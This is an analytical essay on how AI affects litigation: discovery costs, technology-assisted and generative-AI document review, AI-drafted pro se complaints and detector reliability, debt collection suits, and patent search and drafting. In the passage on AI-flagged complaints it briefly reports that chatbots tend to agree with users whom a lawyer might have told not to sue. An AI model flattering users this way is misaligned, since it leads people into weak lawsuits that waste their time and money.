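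In the survey's major cases that went to trial in 2008, the parties produced an average of 4,980,441 pages in discovery and marked 4,772 as exhibits, or about one in a thousand. Some of that discovery was surely wasteful, but the ratio doesn't show how much. Finding a few incriminating emails requires going through a lot of harmless ones, so the ratio would look much the same in a search that was well worth its cost.

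### The ordinary case

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, got a very different picture by asking lawyers about particular cases that had just ended. Lee and Willging (2009), in *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, sampled cases that closed in the last quarter of 2008, and about 47% of the lawyers they approached replied. The results at the median were:

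| | Plaintiffs | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total litigation cost | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Discovery's share of that cost | 20% | 27% |
| Amount at stake | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Discovery cost as a share of the stakes | 1.6% | 3.3% |

In cases with electronic discovery, it accounted for a median of only 5% of plaintiffs' discovery costs and 10% of defendants'. More than half of the lawyers thought the cost of discovery was about right for what their client had at stake, and a majority said the cost had no effect on the chance of settlement.

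Lawyers' general impressions are much gloomier than their reports of actual cases. In a survey by the American Bar Association (ABA) from the same period, 82% of litigators called discovery too expensive. Their median guess was that discovery made up 70% of the cost of a case that never reached trial. Lahav (2018), in *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse*, suggests that reliable evidence is so scarce that people rely on their prior views, which rest on a few memorable examples.

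Lawyers for Civil Justice objected that the Center's sample was full of civil rights cases and lawyers practising alone, and so had little to do with large companies. That is fair, but the companies' "major" cases are not typical of lawsuits either. In the Center's data, the most expensive 5% of cases cost defendants $300,000 or more, and nearly all the major cases would fall in or near that group. The two surveys are compatible if discovery is cheap in most lawsuits and very expensive in a few.

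The Center's data also allow a rough version of the test described earlier, in which a 99% fall in the price of work has the same effect on effort as a hundredfold rise in the stakes. A follow-up report, *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (Lee and Willging 2010), estimated that 1% higher stakes went with only 0.25% higher costs, for plaintiffs and defendants alike. At that rate, a case with a hundred times the stakes costs about 3.2 times as much. In a $1 million case that now costs each side $250,000, each side would therefore use about 3.2 times as much work at a hundredth of the price, and pay about $7,900, a saving of 97%.

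The true saving is probably smaller. The estimate holds constant the length of the case, its complexity, the number of depositions and the size of the law firm, and higher stakes raise spending partly through those factors. Lawyers' guesses about the stakes are also rough, which tends to make the measured relationship weaker than the real one. Even if the right figure were 0.75 instead of 0.25, the bill would still fall by about two thirds. But people staffed all these cases, so the estimate can't reflect any extra spending that arises because AI agents are easier to add than lawyers.

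### Where the money went

The best breakdown of the cost of producing electronic documents is RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (Pace and Zakaras, 2012). Eight very large companies volunteered figures for 57 cases they chose themselves, so the results don't represent corporate litigation in general. Collecting the documents typically took 8% of the cost, and processing them, for example by removing duplicates, took 19%. The other 73% went on review, in which lawyers decide which documents are relevant and which they may withhold.

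RAND saw little chance of making human reviewers much faster. The most optimistic claims were that a reviewer could get through about 100 documents an hour, or one every 36 seconds. A trained speed reader reads about 600 words in that time and understands half of them.

Human review, which had taken up most of litigants' production budgets for decades, was also unreliable. In one study that RAND describes, seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions judged the same 28,000 documents, sorted into 12,000 groups. One team found 23% of the groups relevant to the request and another 54%. RAND attributes most such disagreement to reviewers' mistakes rather than to unclear documents.

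### Teaching software to review

Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, works somewhat like a spam filter. Lawyers read a sample of the documents and mark each as relevant or not. The software learns which words and patterns go with each label and gives every document a score, its estimated probability of being relevant. The lawyers then check another batch, which may be the highest-scoring documents, the borderline ones or a random selection. They correct the mistakes and the software recalculates the scores. After enough rounds the scores stop changing much, and the lawyers choose a cut-off. They usually still read the documents above it, mainly to catch confidential ones, and check a random sample of those below it to see what the software missed.

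A search's recall is the share of the relevant documents that it finds, and its precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. If a collection of one million documents contains 10,000 relevant ones, and the software selects 12,000 documents of which 8,000 are relevant, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. The requesting party cares most about recall, because the 2,000 missed documents may include the one that would win the case, while low precision mostly wastes time.

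Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many relevant documents there are without reading everything. In the example, 988,000 documents fall below the cut-off, and a random sample of 2,400 of them would contain about five relevant ones. A count that small varies a lot by chance, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 92%, which leaves room for the two sides' experts to disagree.

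Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, published the most influential comparison of technology-assisted and human review in 2011. They used results from a government-run research exercise on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. Averaged over five search topics, the technology-assisted reviews had a recall of 77% and a precision of 85%, compared with 59% and 32% for people reading everything. The technology-assisted reviews required people to read only 1.9% of the documents, which Grossman and Cormack called a fifty-fold saving. They had picked two of the strongest teams in the exercise, one of them Cormack's own, so the results are better evidence of what good technology-assisted review could do than of how the average vendor performed. Engstrom and Gelbach, reviewing later studies, conclude that well-run software matches or beats people on recall and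 almost certainly beats them on precision.

At the end of 2011, RAND could not find a publicised case in which anyone had used predictive coding. In February 2012, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination suit with about three million emails. The defendant agreed to show the plaintiffs the non-confidential documents it used to train the software, and to check a sample of the emails that the software rejected. It wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, which at $5 each would cost $200,000. Peck refused to set a cutoff until the results showed how far down the ranking relevant documents appeared. The plaintiffs still objected that they had no good way to tell whether the method worked.

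After that the software spread steadily. Engstrom and Gelbach cite a 2018 survey in which 54% of companies had used it. In a 2014 tax case, an expert testified that it would cut the cost of one search from $500,000 to $80,000.

### Did total costs fall?

Nobody has measured well how digital documents changed the cost of discovery. The Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute tried to repeat the Federal Judicial Center's survey with cases that closed in late 2018, but its *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel* (2019) received 91 responses, too few to support any conclusion.

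An older comparison is evidence against a steep rise in discovery costs from digitisation. Engstrom and Gelbach point out that the Center's 1998 study put discovery at half of all litigation costs in cases that had any, about twice the share the Center found in 2009. Email became standard in offices between the two studies. Their methods differ, so the fall may not be real, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a large increase in the typical case. In the largest cases, discovery can still account for as much as three quarters of the total.

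Most likely, the cost per document fell sharply, the number of documents rose, and discovery in large cases remained expensive. In most other cases, discovery never cost much. Even if software had made it free, the median defendant in 2008 would have saved 27% of a total bill of $20,000.

Engstrom and Gelbach expected total discovery costs to fall from there. They argue that much of what matters in a lawsuit is communication between people, who have only so much time to write to each other. They cite a forecast that the average office worker's daily email traffic would grow from 122 messages in 2015 to just 126 in 2019. If the volume of documents grows slowly while the cost of searching each one falls quickly, the total cost must eventually fall.

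They also saw a risk, as Curl and colleagues report. Proportionality weighs the burden of a request against its likely benefit, so a judge may allow wider requests when each document costs less to review. Suppose a plaintiff in a $500,000 case asks for the emails of fifty more employees. The judge will probably refuse if the search would cost $200,000, but has little reason to if it would cost $5,000. The main rule against excessive discovery therefore becomes looser as review gets cheaper, even if its wording stays the same.

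This need not push the total cost back up to where it was. In the example, the defendant pays an extra $5,000 but saves most of the cost of searching the files the judge would have allowed anyway. The total rises only if requests grow by a larger factor than the price falls. Beyond the few dozen people most involved in a dispute, the next thousand employees probably know very little about it, so in most cases requests are unlikely to grow a hundredfold.

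### Generative AI as the reviewer

Generative AI removes the training stage. A lawyer writes instructions that describe the dispute, the people involved and what counts as relevant. The model uses them to classify each document, usually giving a short reason and the passage it relied on. The lawyer checks a sample, revises the instructions to fix any errors, and then runs the model on the whole collection. Small cases benefit most because the older software needed many examples to learn from, and RAND listed small document sets among that software's weak points.

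The computing itself costs almost nothing. In 2025 developers typically charged between $1 and $3 for their mainstream models to read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A 600-word email with 900 words of instructions comes to about 2,000 tokens, so reading it cost between 0.2 and 0.6 cents. A contract lawyer who earns $50 an hour and reads 50 documents an hour costs a dollar per document. At these rates, reading a million documents costs $2,000 to $6,000 with a model and $1 million with contract lawyers. Clients pay more than the computing cost because vendors charge for storage and software, and lawyers still have to write the instructions and check the results.

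Accuracy is harder to measure. Most published figures come from vendors and from law firms that use their products, on documents they selected, so they are a poor guide to how a model will do on an opponent's messiest files. The answers used to score models are also unreliable. If two teams of trained lawyers can differ as widely as 23% and 54%, some of a model's apparent errors will be mistakes by the people who marked the answers.

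Lawyers have started to argue over whether a party must reveal the instructions it gives an AI for reviewing documents. In *Da Silva Moore* the plaintiffs could see the documents used to train the review software. Instructions now serve the same purpose, but they may also reveal the lawyers' view of the case, and American law strongly protects a lawyer's private thinking. The closest ruling is from August 2024, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by book authors. The judge held that the prompts the authors' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT before suing reflected the lawyers' opinions, so OpenAI could not see them, except for those the authors had relied on in their complaint. A party reviewing its own documents could argue the same about its instructions.

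The requesting side can ask for a validation sample instead, which reveals nothing about strategy but leaves the wide margin of error described above. A larger sample narrows the margin, but people have to review more documents. The requesting side can also ask for a second run with different instructions, and when that costs a few thousand dollars, the other side can no longer easily object to the expense.

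### Records that AI creates

AI also creates more records for discovery. In the copyright suits that the *New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That November she ordered it to hand over 20 million of them with the users' identities removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations were central to the case because the publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

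In most lawsuits the new material will be more mundane, such as employees' questions to chatbots about contracts, complaints and colleagues. Employees often write to chatbots more frankly than they would to another person, and may wrongly assume that the exchanges are confidential. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could use documents a fraud defendant had created with the chatbot Claude while preparing his defence. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant had not been acting on his lawyers' instructions.

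Meeting transcripts may add even more. An hour of conversation comes to about 9,000 words, and until recently most meetings left behind a few lines of notes or nothing at all. This weakens Engstrom and Gelbach's argument that human attention limits the supply of evidence, because meetings now produce a full written record without taking any longer, and AI agents can write logs without taking up anyone's time. A company can keep fewer records by switching off transcription or deleting files on a regular schedule, but once it expects a lawsuit it has to keep whatever may be relevant.

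## Who files lawsuits when drafting costs almost nothing?

Cheap document review saves money for people already in a lawsuit, but cheap drafting can also lead people to sue who otherwise would not, because it removes much of the work of suing without a lawyer. Federal court records suggest this has begun, though researchers disagree about how much of the change AI has caused.

### More people suing on their own

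*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions and mass litigation. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases each year had a pro se litigant, meaning one without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Filings by people with lawyers did not fall.

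The increase came from plaintiffs. Cases with a pro se plaintiff roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. One possible reason is that a plaintiff can spend months with a chatbot before suing, while a defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to answer.

Shah and Levy sort federal cases into 86 categories and call a category "simple" if people often represented themselves in it before AI. Civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination are simple by this measure, while patents, product liability and insurance are "complex". The pro se share rose sharply in the simple categories and barely moved in the complex ones. The labels are imprecise, since a civil rights case can be very hard to win. But 94% of the simple cases start with an original complaint, in which the plaintiff describes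 what happened and names a law that someone broke, and chatbots are good at writing those. In 30% of the complex cases, the plaintiff instead has to find a legal error in a decision by an agency or another court.

All but six states had more pro se filings in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Vermont was the most extreme case, going from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking the court to make the immigration agency decide delayed applications. They had picked Vermont because its small court worked quickly, and they shared instructions online. One Reddit user described getting a draft from Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it.

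### Busier cases, similar results

Shah and Levy also counted docket entries (recorded events such as motions, responses and orders) in the 54 federal districts with full data. Pro se cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than pro se cases did before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases must have grown by about 87%. In cases where the parties had lawyers, entries per case rose by 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5.

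The 38% and the 23% describe different lawsuits, so they don't show two opponents escalating against each other, even though Shah and Levy put them under the heading "Symmetric, not one-sided". When a homeowner sues her bank without a lawyer, her motions, the bank's responses and the judge's orders all count towards the pro se figure. Every entry in a suit between two companies counts towards the other figure. The homeowner and the judge could account for all the extra entries in her case while the bank does no more than before. Shah and Levy mention an "arms race" between litigants only as a possibility.

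Pro se cases took about as long as they did before AI. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%, and 23% settled, up from 20%. Pro se litigants clearly lost 13%, down from 19%, and won less than 1% in both periods. Because there were many more cases, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those settlements may be worth very little, but many of the people who got them might not have sued before.

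### How many complaints did AI write?

Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The 18% figure is often cited as if it were about people without lawyers. Even Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critical reply to the study, describes the sample as filings by self-represented litigants.

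The sample covers complaints of every kind. It comes from a public archive that lawyers, journalists and researchers add to when they download documents, so pro se complaints are less common there than in the courts. Pro se litigants brought only about a fifth of federal cases by late 2025, so lawyers probably wrote some of the flagged complaints. The sample has only 200 complaints from 2026, so the true rate for that year could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

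*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) gives the best figure for AI use in pro se complaints alone. It covers 12,842 complaints from civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory". The study flags complaints that score high on a combination of similar sentence lengths, words that chatbots favour and varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score high, so the study subtracts that baseline. The remainder is about 10% of the complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, or 14% excluding those on standard court forms. These figures are averages over three years in which AI use grew quickly, and they miss people who asked a chatbot for advice but wrote the complaint themselves.

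*Detection Objection*, a Stanford paper from November 2026, shows how unreliable such figures can be. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which gives a detector less evidence to use.

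The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found fabricated citations, since those almost certainly came from AI. They then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the share rose from close to zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco. Both counties' figures exclude debt collection cases. The method probably misses careful AI users, because its examples of AI writing come from people who didn't check their citations.

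Some detector results are still credible despite the range from 10% to 98%. Shah and Levy's detector raised one false alarm in 800 real complaints, so probably few of its recent flags are false, though it may have missed many AI-written complaints. All three studies find a steep rise, but none establishes the level.

### Do AI-written complaints do worse?

In Cohen-Sasson's study, judges dismissed 61.1% of the finished cases with AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the other finished cases. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Plaintiffs in flagged cases won slightly less often, but only about three of them won, too few for a reliable comparison.

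The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot has only the facts its user supplies. Cohen-Sasson suggests two other reasons for the poor results. The effort of writing a complaint used to deter people from bringing weak claims, and chatbots tend to agree with users whom a lawyer might have told not to sue. The flagged complaints came more often from people with no earlier case in the sample (79% against 70%), so serial litigants are not the main explanation.

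Part of the gap may arise because the study can compare only cases that are already over. AI use grew throughout the period, so flagged cases are more recent on average, and a recent case that is already over must have ended quickly. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by following every case for the same 180 days, but they don't separate AI-written complaints from the rest. Their finding that outcomes hardly changed is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's. If 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the others, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

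### Did AI cause the rise?

Georgetown Law argues that Shah and Levy's data can't show that AI is responsible for the rise in pro se filings. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their bills can't afford lawyers. The "simple" categories also cover disputes that poorer people tend to have, while patent holders and investors can usually afford lawyers. Pro se filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, before people could use chatbots to draft them. The largest jump came in 2025, as the Trump administration cut back the federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination.

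Debt explains less of the increase than it seems to, because people who fall behind on their bills mostly become defendants, and the number of pro se defendants fell. Hardship could still lead people to sue, for example over a lost job or to stop a foreclosure. The retreat of federal enforcement is harder to rule out, because the civil rights cases it might affect account for much of the increase. But the pro se share had already reached 14.5% in the year ending September 2024, before the administration took office.

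Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI explains the rise in self-represented (pro se) litigants by comparing ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. Any local change, such as a new filing fee or a backlog, should affect both, but most prisoners can't use a chatbot. Relative to the prisoners' share, the pro se share of ordinary cases rose by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. Adjusting for the earlier trend reduces the 2025 figure to 5.7. The comparison makes a general change in the courts an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. About nine in ten prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise, and cuts to consumer protection or civil rights enforcement would affect the two groups differently.

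The pattern across case types is better evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' model, AI leads to new claims by making drafting easier, so it should have the most effect where people have to write a lot. The share of civil rights plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26% to 38%, while filings did not increase in California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form. In Social Security appeals, the share without lawyers fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. Most of those claims are handled by representatives whose fees are capped by law, so claimants had less reason to represent themselves.

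Zhang and colleagues also find that household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend. It was already 9% above trend in 2022, so AI probably didn't cause most of the increase, but there is no sign that large numbers of people have stopped using lawyers. Most of the new plaintiffs are more likely to be people who would otherwise have dropped their claims than people who would have hired a lawyer.

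In Cohen-Sasson's data, pro se plaintiffs filed 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about 35% of the later cases are above the old level. Only about 10% of complaints showed visible signs of AI drafting. Even if none of those would have been filed without AI, by this rough calculation they would make up less than a third of the increase. The rest could come from AI use that the measure misses, or from hardship or politics. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has yet shown whether AI brings in cases that would otherwise have stayed out of court. AI is probably a large part of the explanation, given the timing and the case types, but no one has measured how large.

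Georgetown Law also objects to Shah and Levy calling pro se cases a "burden" on the courts, which it thinks blames people for using the only help they can afford. It points out that these litigants now lose less often and settle more, though dismissals and losses together fell only slightly, from 79% to 76% of finished cases. Still, judges have to read good claims as well as bad ones, so the extra work alone doesn't show that these people should have stayed out of court. Georgetown Law would rather criticize the companies that file debt suits in bulk.

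### Debt collectors automated first

Creditors were filing suits in bulk long before ChatGPT. They brought up to 4.7 million debt cases in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025), and filings rose sharply over the next two years. Filings kept rising in 2025, when St. Louis County, Missouri, had 198% of its 2019 total, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). A few companies bring many of these cases. In Massachusetts, three debt buyers filed more than half of the consumer debt suits in 2025, according to GBH (2026).

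It isn't clear how much AI has added to the number of lawsuits. In Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts says that nothing in the economy explains the recent growth in contract cases, which include debt suits, but that generative AI might. Pew, however, links the growth to inflation and record household debt. Ordinary software already made bulk filing easy, because debt complaints differ mainly in name, amount and dates.

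Few people sued over a debt contest the case. Up to 82% of debt suits end in default judgments, and often fewer than 4% of defendants have a lawyer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022). When the defendant doesn't respond, only the court can check the creditor's claim, and it has little time. In Los Angeles, where staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, Worledge and colleagues found that law students needed about 14 minutes to make the checks that court attorneys make in four. Their sample included more than 90 cases chosen because the creditor had requested a default judgment, and the court had granted every request. From the errors they found, they estimate that Los Angeles alone may grant more than a thousand faulty default judgments a year.

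### If defendants could answer cheaply too

Bulk filing pays because most defendants don't respond. Suppose a debt buyer files 1,000 suits, and each costs $300, plus $1,000 if the defendant responds. When 6% of defendants respond, as in Los Angeles, the suits cost $360,000. If AI helped raise that share to half of all defendants, the cost would rise to $800,000. But if AI also cut the creditor's cost of handling a response from $1,000 to $200, the total would be only $400,000.

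Creditors would still have to prove the debt. California requires a debt buyer to show the balance, the date of the last payment and every company that has owned the debt. If the original lender didn't keep the records, AI can't supply them. Creditors would probably drop some of their weakest cases once defendants began to ask for this evidence. A 2014 California law that required more documentation reduced default judgments for at least a few years, according to Debt Collection Lab, a research group.

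Many defendants would still lose, because they owe the money. In Worledge and colleagues' audit, at most 14% of the judgments should have been refused or reduced, but that figure covers only errors visible in the creditor's own papers. A defendant who answers can also say that they already paid or that the debt belongs to someone else, and can often negotiate a smaller payment.

It is hard to say how much legal help improves these outcomes. Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* found that defendants with a lawyer were 91.1% less likely to lose by default across 190,085 cases in four places. Part of that difference is almost automatic, because a lawyer starts by responding to the suit. People who hire lawyers may also have better defences.

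Cheap drafting may not persuade many people to respond to lawsuits, because some never receive the papers and others assume they have no defence. If they did respond, court workloads would rise quickly. Los Angeles court staff spend about 2,000 hours a year on 30,000 default requests, at four minutes each. Half-hour hearings for half of those cases would take 7,500 hours.

### Are both sides escalating?

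There is very little evidence so far that opponents are using AI to escalate against each other. The closest is the 23% rise in docket entries that Shah and Levy found in cases where the parties had lawyers, since lawyers on both sides can use AI. But the count includes the court's own orders and notices and doesn't show which party filed more. A two-page request for more time and a long brief also count as one entry each, so the amount of argument could have grown a lot without a matching rise in entries.

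Law firms' working hours don't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues report that large firms' corporate, litigation and employment practices billed 6% to 9% more hours in 2025 than in 2019. Cheap drafting has clearly not left lawyers in these practices short of work, but much of the gap between them and shrinking practices such as patents already existed by 2022.

Individual cases have gone differently. Law360 describes Nan Zhong, a Google software engineering manager who sued four universities for discrimination after they rejected his son. He had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the case. Zhong uses AI to find mistakes in the universities' filings and to answer their lawyers' threats, and has partly defeated a motion to dismiss. An Ohio defence lawyer describes a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped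 her write. The judge struck out most of them and then ended the case, although the lawyer thought the plaintiff could have recovered something with proper help.

Companies facing AI-assisted lawsuits may try to resolve them quickly rather than respond by writing more. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise companies to assess each claim early to keep costs down. A company that follows this advice might settle a decent claim and move quickly to dismiss a hopeless one.

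To detect escalation, researchers would need to follow both sides of the same case. Federal dockets normally record who filed each document, so researchers can count each party's pages separately and leave out the court's entries. Optional filings, such as new motions and extra discovery requests, are a better sign of escalation than replies, because a party that receives a motion usually has to oppose it or risk losing. Researchers could also use the timestamps of optional filings to test Katz's prediction that only the underdog's extra work provokes the other side.

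Researchers would also need to know which parties used AI. Detectors don't show this reliably, but comparing judges could help, because many federal courts assign judges at random and some judges have issued their own orders on AI. If AI is causing escalation, similar cases should produce fewer optional filings under the judges who restrict it most.

The last missing evidence is the parties' legal bills, which court records don't contain. Comparing bills for similar cases before and after AI would help to show whether the parties are spending their savings from cheaper drafting.

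## How do patent disputes change when search and drafting are cheap?

Patent cases are closer than most lawsuits to a contest in which both sides have AI. Few involve a party without a lawyer, and that share has barely changed. Much of the work is also reading and writing technical text, which language models do well.

### From application to challenge

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. The application contains a description and numbered claims, each a single sentence defining something the owner wants to control. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) compares the claims with the prior art, which is anything already public, to check that each claimed invention is new and not obvious. A claim is not new if one earlier document describes every part of it. It is obvious if a person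 of ordinary skill in the field would have come up with it from what was already known, often by combining two or three documents.

A patent examiner usually rejects some claims at first, and the applicant narrows them or argues back. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman estimated in 2017 that an examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, including the search and all the correspondence. They also found that examiners grant more patents when a promotion leaves them less time for each application.

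A patent owner can sue for infringement in federal court, where the defendant usually argues that its product falls outside the claims and that the claims are invalid. The defendant can also ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the USPTO, to cancel the claims through inter partes review. If the office decides to take up the petition, a step called institution, the Board normally rules within a year. The Board considers only patents and printed publications, and the challenger has to show that a claim is more likely than not invalid, while a court requires clear and convincing evidence. More than 80% of reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the challenger also disputes the patent's validity, according to USPTO figures in C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a presentation by a group that campaigns for stronger patent rights. Both sides therefore often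 pay to argue about the same documents twice.

### What each side pays

The American Intellectual Property Law Association asks patent lawyers what cases cost. Its *Report of the Economic Survey 2025* (2025) gives these median costs for 2024, through trial and any appeal. A non-practising entity is a company that owns patents but makes no products.

| Amount at risk | Infringement suits in general | Defending against a non-practising entity |
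|---|---|---|
| Less than $1 million | $450,000 | $550,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $750,000 | $1,350,000 |
| $10 million to $25 million | $2,000,000 | $2,250,000 |
| $25 million or more | $3,500,000 | $4,000,000 |

Only a few dozen lawyers answered these questions, so the figures are rough, but they allow another version of the test that compares large and small cases. If a typical case is worth $500,000 in the smallest group and $50 million in the largest, the stakes are a hundred times higher but the cost is only about eight times higher. Making work 99% cheaper would then cut each side's bill in the small case from $450,000 to about $35,000. This 92% saving is somewhat less than the 97% implied by the Federal Judicial Center's data on ordinary cases. The $50 million is a guess because the largest group has no upper limit.

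A Board review costs less than most trials. For an electrical or computer patent, the median cost was $150,000 through the filing of the petition, $355,000 through the end of the hearing and $500,000 with an appeal. Those figures exclude the prior-art search and the Board's own fees of about $50,000. AI won't reduce those fees.

Patent litigation was getting cheaper before AI could do much of the work. In cases worth $1 million to $10 million, the median cost fell from $2 million in 2014 to $1 million in 2022 and $750,000 in 2024.

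### Drafting more claims

Applicants are the first to gain from cheap drafting. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* quotes current and former Google and Meta lawyers who say that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer the AI's drafts. Google sells AI, so its lawyers are not neutral, but an AI assistant also raised the quality of drafts in the trial with 133 patent lawyers.

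A good application contains both broad and narrow claims. A broad claim covers more products but is more likely to overlap with an earlier invention. AI can write hundreds of versions and check each against the prior art before the applicant files. Fees limit how many of these versions reach the examiner. A large company pays $200 for each claim beyond the twentieth, so an application with 200 claims would cost an extra $36,000, however little the drafting cost.

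Applicants can get around some of this by waiting. A continuation is a follow-on application that keeps the original filing date, so an applicant can study a competitor's new product and then write claims that cover it. The original description has to support the new claims, but cheap drafting makes it easy to include hundreds of variations in case one turns out to be useful.

It isn't clear that cheap search and drafting have increased the number of patent applications. *Why IPR Slowdown Has Not Led To More Patent Litigation* (Phillips, O'Brien and Chagnon, 2026) describes filings as strong but doesn't attribute that to AI. *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026) reports a World Intellectual Property Organization finding that published patent families on generative AI grew more in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous decade.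 But those families cover inventions about AI, and people may have written all of the applications themselves.

### One search for an old document

Suppose a competitor sues the oven manufacturer over a patent it applied for in 2016. Claim 1 covers an oven with

- a heating element,
- a camera pointed at the food,
- a controller that judges from the picture how brown the food is, and
- a setting that lowers the heat once the food reaches a chosen colour.

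Claim 2 adds a fan that keeps steam off the lens. Claim 3 adds software that learns which colour the user likes.

The manufacturer's AI begins by splitting each claim into its features, as an examiner would. *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026) builds a test of this step from 3,658 claims and the passages that European examiners cited against each feature. The AI then searches for every feature under many names, such as "browning", "crust colour" and "toast shade", in Japanese, German and Korean as well as English. A human searcher on a $10,000 budget might stop after the main patent databases, but an AI agent can also search theses, repair manuals and old trade magazines, and compare everything it finds with each feature of the claims.

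Suppose the AI finds a 1998 Japanese application for a rice-cracker oven with a camera. That oven only rings a bell when the crackers are brown, so the application alone can't show that claim 1 is old. The AI then finds a 2007 German thesis about a bread factory that describes all four features of the claim. A person still has to check the translation and prove when the library made the thesis available, but claim 1 is now at serious risk of being ruled invalid.

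The owner can't run an equivalent search, because no document proves that an idea was new. It can only answer what the manufacturer finds, perhaps by arguing that the thesis measured the crust's temperature rather than its colour. In the pure contest only relative effort matters, but here the result also depends on whether the thesis exists. If it does, a thorough search will probably find it, whatever the owner spends. More searching won't help the manufacturer if there is no such document. AI search should therefore help defendants most against patents that the office should never have granted.

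The manufacturer's advantage is smaller when the owner has many claims. The manufacturer needs only one good document to defeat a claim, but the owner can win damages with a single claim that survives and covers the product. If the manufacturer has an 80% chance of defeating each claim, and the chances are independent, it defeats all of them about 51% of the time when there are three claims and 11% when there are ten. If better search raises the chance per claim to 95%, it defeats all ten 60% of the time. Real claims overlap, so one document often defeats several, and judges usually make owners choose a limited number before trial. Still, cheap drafting helps the owner add claims, which works against the manufacturer's gain from cheap search.

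Researchers have only recently begun to test the whole process. *Novel or Not?* (2026) introduces 1,000 tasks in which a model must find the prior art itself, rather than judge documents someone has already selected.

### Finding someone to sue

Patent owners can also use AI to break thousands of claims into features, compare them with product manuals and technical documents, and rank the companies most likely to infringe. The law firm Fish & Richardson predicts in *The AI Arms Race in Patent Litigation* that this will make smaller cases worth bringing. Complex cases used to be worth bringing only if the owner hoped to win tens of millions of dollars. The firm also says that plaintiffs' lawyers already use AI to pick targets and screen claims, but it gives no figures and has an interest in making companies worry about being sued.

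In a nuisance suit, the owner of a weak patent sues many companies and offers to settle with each for less than an initial defence would cost. A developer quoted on Techdirt's *patent trolls* page puts that cost at about $50,000, close to AIPLA's figures for the first stage of a case. Suppose an owner spends $5,000 to bring each suit, including the court's $405 fee, and settles for $45,000, a profit of $40,000. If AI cuts both sides' legal costs by 90%, the owner spends about $865 per suit and can demand only about $4,500. The owner would have to sue eleven times as many companies to make the same money. AI may find that many targets for a vague software patent, but probably not for a patent on a particular pump.

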